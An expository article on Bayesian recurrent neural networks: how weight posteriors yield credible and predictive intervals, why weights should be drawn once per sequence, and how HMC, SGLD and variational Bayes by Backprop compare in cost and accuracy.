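# Bayesian recurrent neural networks: credible intervals, computational cost and changes to architecture

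## Recurrent networks, weight posteriors and the intervals they give

A Bayesian recurrent neural network is a neural network for sequences whose weights, its adjustable numbers, have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Each plausible setting of the weights gives its own forecast, and the spread of those forecasts gives an interval, whereas an ordinary network returns a single forecast. Researchers have used Bayesian recurrent networks for language modelling, image captioning and time-series forecasting. The width of the interval can matter as much as its centre. Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions*, give the example of a clinician who must decide when a critically ill patient can safely have antibiotics, weighing the likely benefit against uncertain side effects.

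*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) traces Bayesian work on neural networks back to a 1991 paper by Buntine and Weigend, and lists a recurrent version from 2010. Nobody has ever been able to compute the exact distribution over the weights for a network of useful size, so every working system approximates it.

### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes in one element of a sequence at a time, such as a word or an hour's electricity demand, and keeps a running summary of what it has read so far. That summary is the hidden state. At each step the network combines the new input with the previous state. In the simple form that Gal and Ghahramani (2015) use in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, the update is

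hₜ = g(xₜW + hₜ₋₁U + b)

where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state, W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and g is a fixed nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent. A further layer, with weights of its own, turns the state into an output, either after the last step or at every step.

W, U and b have no subscript t because the network applies the same weights at every step. A fixed number of weights can therefore handle a sequence of any length. But an error in U also enters the calculation again at each step, which greatly affects the intervals.

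Researchers train RNNs by backpropagation through time. They first unroll the network over a sequence of T steps into T copies of the update, each feeding the next, which gives an ordinary network T layers deep. They then compute the prediction error and apply the chain rule backwards through the copies to find how the error would change with each weight. Since all the copies share their weights, each weight receives T gradient contributions, as Fortunato and colleagues note, and the training step uses their sum to update the weight. Unrolling a long sequence in full takes too much computation and memory, so in practice programmers cut the sequence into pieces, start each piece from the last state of the one before, and do not pass gradients across the cuts.

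Simple RNNs have trouble learning connections between distant events. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) addresses this by adding a memory cell beside the hidden state. *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes three gates that control the cell, each a small layer with outputs between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much old content the cell keeps, the input gate how much new content enters, and the output gate how much of the cell's content passes to the hidden state. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, the content remains almost unchanged across many steps. The three gates and the layer that proposes new content each have two weight matrices, so an LSTM has eight, while the simple RNN update has two. In both cases, the Bayesian treatment uses a distribution over all the matrices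 together.

### From one set of weights to a distribution

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, usually one that fits the data well without letting the weights grow large. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well but may give different predictions on new data. Gan and colleagues object that using a single setting ignores uncertainty about the weights and may make predictions on new data overconfident.

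The Bayesian approach keeps all of them and gives each a probability. Write w for the whole collection of weights and D for the training data. The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weights before the data come in, often a normal distribution centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed outcomes. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution once the data have had their say:

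p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on w and only scales the result so that the total probability is one. The ranking of weight settings therefore depends only on the numerator, which is large for settings that were plausible beforehand and also fit the data.

To predict an outcome y for a new sequence x, the Bayesian method averages over the posterior:

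p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, interprets the first factor inside the integral as one run of the network with weights w, and the second as the probability of those weights given the data. Ordinary training in effect replaces the second factor with a single spike at the best weights. The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners estimate it by drawing S sets of weights from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and averaging the S predictions.

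The same draws of the weights give the credible interval. A program runs the network over the entire input sequence once with each drawn set of weights and records the output. It then sorts the outputs and cuts off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. With 1,000 draws, the 95% credible interval runs from about the 25th-lowest output to about the 25th-highest. *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which uses empirical quantiles, for Bayesian networks in general.

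Estimating the ends of an interval takes more draws than estimating its centre. Gan and colleagues collected between 17 and 72 draws per dataset and used them for averaging, for which a few dozen can be enough. With 19 independent draws, the range from the lowest output to the highest would contain the next draw only 90% of the time, so a 95% interval would have to extend beyond that range.

### Credible, predictive and confidence intervals

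Suppose an RNN forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand. Three different ranges might appear around its forecast, and published work does not name them consistently.

A credible interval here is a range for the network's noise-free output. This output varies between posterior draws because the weights vary, so the interval reflects only uncertainty about the weights. Given the data, the prior and the architecture, the noise-free output lies inside a 95% credible interval with posterior probability 95%. More data narrow the interval, in principle towards a single point.

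A predictive interval is a range for the demand itself. Tomorrow's demand will differ from even the best possible forecast, because people switch on kettles at random. To build this interval from posterior draws, a program also draws a random outcome from the noise distribution around the output of each network run, then takes quantiles of those outcomes. More data will narrow the interval, but only down to the width that the noise alone produces.

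A confidence interval is a frequentist interval and uses no prior. A 95% level means that if we collected a new training set, retrained the network and recomputed the interval many times, 95% of the intervals should contain the fixed true value. This approach assigns no probability distribution to the weights. The estimates vary because the training data vary, and the distribution of those estimates is called the sampling distribution. Alaa and van der Schaar approximate it by deleting blocks of the training data and estimating how the trained network would have changed.

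Alaa and van der Schaar and Valdenegro-Toro all use "confidence interval" for a range that should contain the outcome. By the definitions above, they mean a predictive interval, which in Alaa and van der Schaar's case comes with a frequentist guarantee. Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, use the plainer "prediction interval" for the same kind of range. Alaa and van der Schaar require the interval at each time step to contain the outcome with the stated probability, whereas Stankevičiūtė and colleagues require the whole future path to stay inside all its intervals at once with that probability.

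Credible and predictive intervals are linked through a formula for the variance. Let f(x, w) be the network's noise-free output and s²(x, w) the variance of the noise around it. Then

Var(y | x, D) = Var[f(x, w)] + E[s²(x, w)]

with the variance and the average on the right both running over the posterior for w. The first term is model uncertainty, which the literature also calls epistemic, and the second is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. A program estimates the first from the variance of its S outputs and the second from the average of its S noise variances. The network may learn the noise variance as an extra output, so that it can be larger for some inputs than for others. Valdenegro-Toro describes total predictive uncertainty in the same way, as a simple addition of the two. The addition holds for variances. Standard deviations and interval widths do not add.

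Confusing a credible interval with a prediction interval can make a sound method look faulty. If the model uncertainty and the noise are both normal, and the noise has twice the standard deviation of the model uncertainty, a correct 95% credible interval will contain the outcome only about 62% of the time, because it covers only the model uncertainty.

The first term also omits the error that comes from choosing the wrong architecture. Valdenegro-Toro counts a badly chosen model among the sources of model uncertainty, but a posterior over the weights of one architecture can't capture this source, because every draw has the same architecture. If no setting of the weights can reproduce the real process, the draws may give very similar predictions that are all wrong.

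### One weight over ten steps

A network with a single weight, w, can show how recurrence affects a credible interval. Suppose the network has no inputs or nonlinearity, its state starts at 1, and each step multiplies the state by w. The forecast after k steps is then wᵏ. Suppose also that the posterior for w is normal, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05.

At step 1 the forecast is w itself, and its 95% credible interval runs from about 0.80 to 1.00. At step 10 the forecast is w¹⁰. Raising positive numbers to the tenth power preserves their order, so the ends of the new interval are the tenth powers of the old ends, about 0.11 and 0.98. The median is 0.35, but the interval runs from almost complete decay to almost none, so modest uncertainty about the weight has become near-total uncertainty about the forecast.

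If the program instead draws a new w from the same posterior at every step, the step-10 forecast becomes a product of ten independent draws, and its 95% interval narrows to about 0.24 to 0.48. At step 1, the forecasts from the two versions have the same distribution.

The interval is narrower in the second program because errors partly cancel. The first program uses one draw for the whole sequence, so a draw that is too low at step 1 is too low at all ten steps, and the errors compound. The second makes a new draw at each step, so a low draw at one step tends to be offset by a high draw at another. The relative spread of the forecast after k steps grows roughly in proportion to k in the first program and to the square root of k in the second. At ten steps, the first program's spread is about 3.2 times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

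If w is one fixed unknown number, the narrow interval is wrong. If the true value is 0.85, one standard deviation below the mean, the true noise-free forecast at step 10 is 0.20, which is below the interval's range of 0.24 to 0.48, and if the true value is 0.95, the forecast is 0.60, which is above it. Under the posterior for a single fixed weight, the interval labelled 95% holds only about 47% of the probability.

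Measurement noise makes the difference a little harder to see. Suppose an instrument measures the state at step 10 with an error whose standard deviation is 0.10. With one draw per sequence, the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.23, and the variance formula gives 0.25 for the measured outcome. Most of that comes from uncertainty about the weight. With a new draw at every step, the two standard deviations fall to 0.06 and 0.12, and a reader would conclude that most of the uncertainty came from the instrument.

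The posterior describes uncertainty about one set of weights, w, that generated the entire sequence. The probability of a whole future path is therefore the average, over w, of the product of the step-by-step probabilities. Redrawing the weights at each step averages each factor separately before multiplying, which moves the centre of the forecast from 0.40, the mean of w¹⁰, to 0.35, the tenth power of the mean. Two groups working on Bayesian RNNs reached the same rule, one draw of the weights per sequence, from their training objectives. Gal and Ghahramani write the network's output as one function nested inside itself T times, with the same draw of the weights at every level. Fortunato and colleagues conclude that the sampled weights should stay fixed throughout the sequence.

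Control engineers have met the same problem with Gaussian processes, models that put a probability distribution on functions directly. In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) first simulated a simpler system that multiplies its state by 0.95 + θ at each step, with θ unknown. They ran 20,000 trajectories with θ drawn once per trajectory, and these spread out far more than trajectories with a new θ at every step. They found that established prediction methods for Gaussian processes often assume this independence between steps without stating it. A later review, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), describes the same hidden assumption in forecasts that proceed one step at a time. Hewing and colleagues can sample trajectories from a Gaussian process correctly, but the computation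 their exact method requires grows with the cube of the number of steps. Sampling is easier with a Bayesian RNN because one draw of the weights fixes the whole function, which the program can then reuse at every step.

Besides making intervals too narrow, redrawing the weights at every step mixes uncertainty about them with noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) compares two ways of simulating the future with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on resampled data. One picks a network at random at every step, and the other keeps the same network for a whole trajectory. Only the second is consistent with the assumption that the real dynamics do not change over time, and it also lets the user separate model uncertainty from noise. With the first, uncertainty about the weights behaves exactly like random disturbance from step to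 step.

Redrawing the weights at every time step is correct when the weights themselves vary with time. *BARNN* (Coscia, Welling and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian recurrent model in which each time step has its own weights, with an approximate posterior that depends on the states so far. Coscia and colleagues argue that weights which adjust over time give sharper and better-calibrated uncertainty, but this has to be tested on each problem. Their argument does not justify redrawing the weights of a network whose posterior describes one constant set.

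### Four positions

All of this assumes that draws from the posterior are available, and researchers disagree about how to get them, or whether to try. In the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts*, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) divide forecasting methods into those that build uncertainty into the model and those that add it to a finished model. Three of the main positions on RNNs belong to the first group and one to the second.

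Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, want to sample from the true posterior. They regard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is exact in the limit, as the most precise tool for studying it, but one that takes too much computation for everyday use. Fortunato and colleagues prefer to learn an approximate posterior during training, with a mean and standard deviation for each weight, and report that this adds little computation. Gal and Ghahramani hold that dropout, which randomly switches off units, already amounts to an approximate posterior if the same units stay off for the whole sequence. Alaa and van der Schaar, and later Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, would leave the trained network as it is and set the intervals from its errors on data withheld from training. They argue that the Bayesian methods require too many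 changes to the network and don't guarantee coverage.

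## The case for sampling the true posterior, and why it cannot be computed exactly

By 2021 researchers had proposed many approximate posteriors for neural networks, and they mostly judged them by benchmark scores. Izmailov and colleagues objected that a method can score well without coming close to the true posterior. As far as they knew, nobody had compared any of these methods with the true posterior on a network of practical size. Closeness to the posterior matters more for credible intervals than for accuracy, because an approximation with the wrong spread gives intervals of the wrong width even if its central forecast is good. They therefore set out to sample the posterior as faithfully as their hardware allowed, without regard to practicality, and to use the samples as a reference for cheaper methods.

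### Why there is no formula

For some models, the posterior can be computed exactly. In linear regression with a normal prior and normal noise, the log of the posterior is a quadratic function of the weights, so the posterior is also normal. Matrix algebra gives its mean and covariance.

Recurrence prevents exact computation of the posterior even without a nonlinearity. In the one-weight network whose forecast after k steps is wᵏ, a measurement y of the state at step 10, with noise variance s², adds the term −(y − w¹⁰)²/2s² to the log posterior. This term is a polynomial of degree 20 in w, and the integral that gives p(D) has no elementary formula. A real RNN has matrices in place of w and applies a nonlinear function at every step.

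The posterior in this example also has two separate peaks, because the prior is centred on zero and w¹⁰ equals (−w)¹⁰, so weights of 0.9 and −0.9 fit the measurement equally well. Larger networks have far more peaks. Renumbering the hidden units of an RNN, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, changes no output. If the units use a hyperbolic tangent, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also changes no output. A network with ten hidden units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions of almost any weight setting. These copies all give the same forecast, so they do not distort the interval. But when regions fit about equally well and give different forecasts, a method that finds only one of them will usually give intervals that are too narrow.

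For a single weight, a program can approximate the posterior by evaluating the likelihood times the prior at a few hundred grid points and adding up the results to normalize it. But an RNN with one input, ten hidden units and one output has 131 weights and biases. A grid with ten values for each would require 10¹³¹ evaluations, far more than any computer could perform. Drawing weights at random from the prior is also impractical, because almost none of the draws would fit the data.

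### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, step by step

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs neither the integral nor the grid. It produces a chain of weight settings, each made from the one before, which in the long run visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. The usual picture is a particle sliding over a landscape in which probable weights lie low. Let L(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w), the log of the numerator in Bayes' rule. One iteration has three stages:

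1. The program draws a random momentum m, with one standard normal number for each weight.
2. It then moves the particle by many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each step adds (Δ/2)∇L(w) to m, adds Δm to w, and adds (Δ/2)∇L(w) to m again, using the gradient at the new w. The gradient pulls the particle towards more probable weights, and the momentum can carry it across less probable ones.
3. Finally it compares the end point (w′, m′) with the start (w, m), and accepts w′ with probability min{1, exp[L(w′) − L(w) + ½|m|² − ½|m′|²]}. After a rejection, the chain records the old w once more.

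If the program could follow the motion exactly, ½|m|² − L(w) would never change, and the program would accept every proposal. Steps of finite size introduce an error, but the acceptance test corrects for it, so HMC is exact in the limit of a long chain. The program never has to compute the intractable p(D), because p(D) is a constant, so its gradient is zero and it cancels in the acceptance test.

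HMC takes so much computation because each leapfrog step needs a new gradient of the log-likelihood, which is a sum over every training sequence. For an RNN, that means backpropagation through time over the entire training set. Using a random subset instead would change the estimated log-likelihood at each step, and the errors would build up along the path. Michael Betancourt, whom Izmailov and colleagues cite, argued in 2015 that HMC is fundamentally incompatible with such subsampling.

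The particle also has to travel far enough for the next sample to differ from the last. If a single weight has a normal posterior with standard deviation α, the particle swings back and forth, and after a quarter of a cycle, a time of πα/2, its position depends only on its random initial momentum and not on where it started. Izmailov and colleagues used this travel time with α set to the prior's standard deviation, arguing that the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior in a large network. For most weights, the posterior standard deviations they later measured were close to the prior's.

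Longer steps would require fewer gradient evaluations, but they also make proposals less likely to be accepted. On an image classifier, increasing the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0001 cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

### Thirty-three million gradients for a film-review classifier

The recurrent network in their experiments is a CNN-LSTM that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A convolutional layer processes short runs of words and passes its output to an LSTM. The design comes from *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), in which Wenzel, Roth and colleagues trained it on 20,000 reviews, using at most 100 tokens of each.

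With a prior variance of 1/40, the quarter-cycle rule gives a travel time of about 0.248. At a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 24,836 leapfrog steps. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each as burn-in and keeping the next 400. This required 24,836 × 450 × 3, or about 33.5 million, gradients on the full training set. Their ordinary training of the same network took 500 passes through the data, so the same computation would have trained it about 67,000 times. On a cluster of 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, each sample took 105 seconds, so one chain took about 13 hours.

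The average over the HMC samples had higher accuracy and a better log-likelihood than every alternative in the comparison. The alternatives included a single ordinary network, an ensemble of 50 such networks, and mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate normal distribution to each weight. The log-likelihood is the average log probability given to the correct label, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. HMC had no clear advantage in calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

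Shorter runs, with 80 samples from one chain for each of three priors, show the level of performance:

| Prior on the weights | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.6% | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two normals | 86.3% | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | −0.304 |

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the prior on the weights. The three priors they compared differ more in shape than in scale, though, so this is a fairly mild test. When they varied the scale separately, a very small variance hurt performance, but every variance they tried still beat ordinary training. This network has far more weights than there are reviews, and the prior dominates the posterior density.

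The standard convergence diagnostic, R̂, compares the variance of all the chains pooled together with the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that a single chain varies about as much as all of them combined. On IMDB, R̂ was below 1.1 for 98% of the predicted probabilities. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space. They may have found equivalent copies of the same network, or they may have failed to explore the posterior fully. When the goal is prediction, the result for the probabilities matters more, but no finite run can rule out a region that every chain missed.

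Izmailov and colleagues also used the reference samples to evaluate methods that need less computation, but they published this comparison only for a non-recurrent image classifier. One HMC chain predicted the same label as the other two chains combined on 94.0% of test images. The best stochastic-gradient sampler agreed with HMC on 92.7%, the ensemble on 91.5% and mean-field variational inference on 88.8%.

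None of this tests a forecast interval, because the IMDB network outputs the probability of a label and there was no numerical outcome for an interval to contain. The closest test in the same work fitted a curve with a non-recurrent network and 120 data points. Two HMC chains gave almost identical bands, and the true curve stayed within three standard deviations of the mean. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the band is very wide and the true curve came from a network with the same architecture and prior as the fitted one.

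A result from the image experiments should worry forecasters more, because time series often drift away from their training data. HMC gave the most faithful posterior but was among the least robust methods when the test images were corrupted with noise, blur and the like. Its accuracy fell to 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble and 71.0% for a single ordinary network.

### Sampling from minibatches

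Stochastic-gradient sampling is the affordable version. It estimates each gradient from a minibatch, a small random subset of the training data, and drops the acceptance test. In its basic form, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the update is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + ηₜ∇L̂(wₜ₋₁) + √(2ηₜ) ξₜ

where ηₜ is the step size and ξₜ is a fresh set of standard normal numbers, one for each weight. L̂ is an estimate of L from M of the N training sequences, with their log-likelihood multiplied by N/M to stand in for the whole set. Without the last term, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which settles near one good setting. The added noise keeps the weights moving, and its size is such that they follow the posterior as the step size shrinks towards zero.

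The samples are biased at any practical step size because no acceptance test corrects for the finite steps. Suppose a single weight has a normal posterior with standard deviation 1. With η = 0.1 and exact gradients, the long-run variance of the samples is 1.05 instead of 1. Minibatches holding a twentieth of the data would add gradient noise with a variance of roughly 20. This raises the long-run variance to 2.1 and makes the credible interval 45% too wide. Reducing η to 0.01 cuts the excess width to 5%, but the chain then needs about ten times as many steps to explore the posterior equally well. Izmailov and colleagues expect samples from full-size networks to be too spread out as well.

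Real minibatch noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to gradients on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. They measured the squared error in the average squared weight, relative to the variance of that square. On one distribution, SGLD's error was 0.033 when the noise was equal in all directions, 0.189 when it was correlated between directions, and 0.328 when it varied from place to place. A full-data sampler had an error of 0.0001. Rescaling each weight's gradient by its own noise level greatly reduced but did not remove the bias of their own method.

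Gan and colleagues brought these samplers to recurrent networks, which by their account nobody had done before. Their largest test used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with 929,000 training words, and LSTMs of three sizes. The score is perplexity, where a value of 100 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words. These are the results when training went through the text in order:

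| Size of LSTM | Gradient descent | Gradient descent with dropout | SGLD | SGLD with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (200 units per layer) | 113.45 | 117.85 | 108.61 | 125.44 |
| Medium (650) | 123.14 | 84.60 | 121.16 | 82.71 |
| Large (1,500) | 127.68 | 80.85 | 131.40 | 78.91 |

Sampling did not always beat optimisation in the experiments by Gan and colleagues, although they write that it did so consistently. SGLD did worse than plain gradient descent on the large network, and adding it to dropout worsened the small network's results. For the medium and large networks, dropout made far more difference than sampling did.

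In a separate test, the small network reached a perplexity of 120.45 with an ordinary optimiser. Averaging several networks saved from that run lowered the perplexity to 114.86, and averaging samples from the noisy run lowered it to 109.44. Roughly half the gain therefore came from averaging without posterior sampling.

The best of these results also don't fully match the theory, which assumes random minibatches. They came from training that went through the text in order and started each minibatch from a hidden state computed with slightly older weights. With random minibatches and hidden states reset to zero, the best perplexity was 94.03 instead of 78.91. Gan and colleagues used the spread of their samples to pick out ambiguous sentences in a classification task, but they did not measure coverage and left a more rigorous use of the uncertainty to later work.

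Little of that later work has used recurrent networks. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) starts each chain from a trained network and uses a different kind of motion from HMC. It also drops the acceptance test, even though it uses full-data gradients, because numerical error grows with the number of weights and a sampler that keeps the test must take ever smaller steps to maintain its acceptance rate. The method computes 120,000 gradients per chain and ran up to ten times faster than a self-tuning version of HMC. None of the sampled networks was recurrent, and the largest had 106,190 weights and used attention layers to classify IMDB reviews.

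One exception is *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (Huang, 2025), whose nine applications include an LSTM that forecasts mortality. Huang's method places a fixed set of normal distributions in weight space, draws samples from each, and adjusts only how much each distribution counts. Huang notes that the fitting criterion can miss isolated peaks, a serious limitation for a posterior with many of them. The recurrent example in Besher and colleagues' 2026 survey uses variational inference.

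### The dispute over cold posteriors

All of this effort assumes that the true posterior is worth having. Wenzel and colleagues doubted it. They studied a family of altered posteriors

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is a "temperature". T = 1 is the posterior from Bayes' rule. A value below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated, as though each training example had appeared 1/T times and the prior had been sharpened to match. On the CNN-LSTM, their stochastic-gradient sampler predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1 it did worse than ordinary training. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1, and asked why anyone should want more accurate approximations to a poor posterior.

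Cooling the posterior to a temperature T below 1 may improve predictions on average, but it makes credible intervals too narrow. If the posterior is normal, cooling multiplies its standard deviation by the square root of T. At T = 0.1, an interval labelled 95% shrinks to about a third of its proper width and contains only about 46% of the true posterior probability.

Wenzel and colleagues tried to rule out a faulty sampler. On small networks with synthetic data, where T = 1 is correct by construction, it agreed closely with HMC. On the CNN-LSTM, the best temperature stayed below 1 at every minibatch size they tried. They suspected the prior, a normal distribution with variance 1 for every weight, but changing its variance did not remove the effect in their image classifier.

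Izmailov and colleagues then ran HMC on the same CNN-LSTM at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at T = 1. Cooling improved only calibration error, and only slightly. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings, they obtained 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% reported in the original publication.

The proposed explanation for the image results is data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each picture. Cooling one image classifier from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised its accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without. This makes sense, since the extra copies carry information that the likelihood leaves out.

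Augmentation can't account for the original IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues used none on text. The two groups used different samplers and different prior variances (1 and 1/40), and neither group isolated the cause of their conflicting results. But Izmailov and colleagues, who used the more accurate sampler, found that cooling this network did not improve its predictions, and running the original code did not reproduce the poor score. The evidence therefore favors Izmailov and colleagues on the one recurrent network that both groups tested.

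Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors assume too much noise in the labels of carefully cleaned datasets, and that cooling the posterior compensates for this. They show that in Gaussian process regression, every temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior under a modified prior. If the same holds roughly for an RNN forecaster, learning the noise variance from the data should make cooling less necessary.

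Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods and four families of prior on image classifiers trained without data augmentation. The family of prior made little difference, but the method made a large one. Cooling markedly helped mean-field variational inference, had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation (a normal distribution centred on the trained weights), and changed little for most methods that keep a set of whole networks. They link the variational result to a 2026 finding by Odgers and others that mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions while underestimating the variance of the weights.

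## The case for learning a distribution over the weights during training

Mean-field variational inference matched HMC least well in the image experiments, but Fortunato and colleagues chose it for recurrent networks. They regard it as a small change to ordinary training, and argue that it gives good uncertainty estimates and reduces overfitting by regularising the network.

Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, had already learned a distribution over the weights of a recurrent network. The network, which was LSTM-based and had 139,536 weights, transcribed the phonemes in TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech. Ordinary training gave a phoneme error rate of 27.1%. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights during training lowered it to 25.4%, and learning a separate noise level for each weight lowered it to 23.8%. Graves drew one set of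 weights per sequence, a rule that other groups derived years later.

Graves's 2011 method learned the standard deviations from an approximate gradient. The exact gradient depends on second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation in a large network, so Graves substituted squares of first derivatives. The substitution is exact only if the network models the data perfectly. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which gets unbiased gradients from ordinary backpropagation. Fortunato and colleagues adapted it to RNNs.

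### The variational loss

Let q(w) be the distribution that training will fit. Here it is a product of independent normal distributions, one for each weight, with means μ and standard deviations σ. The aim is to bring q close to the posterior, and the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

where the average E runs over weights drawn from q. The posterior is unknown, but Bayes' rule allows us to replace log p(w | D) with log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D). This gives

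KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = −E[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w)) + log p(D)

The last term is the intractable one, and it does not depend on q. Training can therefore ignore it and minimise

F = −E[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first part is the usual training loss, averaged over weights drawn from q. The second is the KL term, which measures how much q differs from the prior.

For one weight and a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, the KL term is

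log(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2s² − ½

The μ² part acts like weight decay, which penalises large weights. The log(s/σ) part penalises narrow distributions. With s = 1, halving σ from 0.10 to 0.05 adds about 0.69 to the loss, so training narrows a weight's distribution only if the extra precision improves the fit to the data by more than that. Graves interprets the KL term as the length of the message needed to describe the weights to someone who knows only the prior. In the trained speech network, this length averaged 0.53 bits per weight, so most weights had moved very little from the prior.

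### One training step

Each step of Bayes by Backprop goes as follows:

1. The program draws ε, one standard normal number for each weight.
2. It sets the weights to w = μ + σε.
3. It runs the network with those weights over a minibatch of truncated sequences and backpropagates as usual. This gives g, the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to w.
4. It updates μ using g, and σ using g times ε. Both updates also include a share of the gradient of the KL term.

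Step 4 follows from the chain rule. A small change in μ changes w by the same amount, and a small change in σ changes w by ε times that amount. Blundell and colleagues keep σ positive by writing it as log(1 + exp(ρ)) and training ρ, which can take any value.

This finds a sensible width because the loss and the KL term push σ in opposite directions. When the loss is lowest at a weight's mean, it rises as the drawn weight moves away from the mean, so g has the same sign as ε. Their product gε is then positive, and gradient descent shrinks σ. The KL term pushes σ up with a force of 1/σ, which grows as σ shrinks. If the loss is a parabola with curvature h, and the prior has standard deviation 1, the two forces balance when 1/σ² = h + 1. A curvature of 399 gives σ = 0.05, which for a single weight is exactly the posterior's standard deviation.

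Training uses one draw of the weights per minibatch, which makes the gradients noisy but keeps the amount of computation per step close to that of ordinary training. The version that Fortunato and colleagues tested ran at 0.7 times the speed of the original network.

### Counting the KL term once

An RNN applies its weights at every time step, and a programmer could easily add the KL term at every step too. That would be wrong. For a sequence of length T the loss is

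F = −E[log p(y₁, …, y_T | w, x₁, …, x_T)] + KL(q ‖ p(w))

The likelihood has T factors, but there is only one KL term because there is only one set of weights. In Graves's terms, the sender transmits the weights once for the whole dataset, no matter how often the receiver uses them.

In the parabola example, mistakenly counting the KL term ten times gives 1/σ² = (h + 10)/10. This raises the fitted standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.16 and makes the credible interval for that weight about three times too wide.

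Training processes the data in pieces, so the KL term has to be divided among the updates. Fortunato and colleagues split the data into B minibatches and cut each long sequence into C pieces. Each update then includes 1/(BC) of the KL term, and the shares add up to one over a full pass. With 10 minibatches of sequences cut into 50 pieces, a pass has 500 updates and each includes 1/500 of the KL term.

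Anyone copying their printed algorithm should check what B means, because the algorithm also divides the gradient of the prediction loss by B, which gives the KL term a relative weight of 1/C. That weight is correct if B is the number of sequences processed in parallel, since a pass through the data then has only C updates.

The minibatches need not get equal shares of the KL term. Blundell and colleagues gave the first minibatch of each pass slightly more than half of it, and each later minibatch half the share of the one before. The prior then dominates the first few updates, and the data dominates the rest. They found that this worked well.

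Truncation also breaks the rule of one draw per sequence. Fortunato and colleagues draw new weights for every minibatch, so the weights stay fixed within each truncated piece but not across a whole sequence. This is a compromise for training, and a program that computes forecast intervals afterwards can still use one draw per sequence.

### A prior with two widths

The prior in these experiments is a mixture of two normal distributions, both centred on zero:

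p(w) = π N(0, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(0, σ₂²)

for each weight, where π is the share of the wide component. Fortunato and colleagues tried values of σ₁ between 0.14 and 1 and of σ₂ between 0.0003 and 0.0025. The narrow component holds unneeded weights very close to zero, while the wide one lets useful weights grow large at a modest penalty. A single normal prior has to compromise between these.

The KL term has no simple formula for this prior, so the program estimates it from the sampled weights as log q(w) − log p(w). Blundell and colleagues compared such estimates with the exact formula, where one exists, and found that neither was better.

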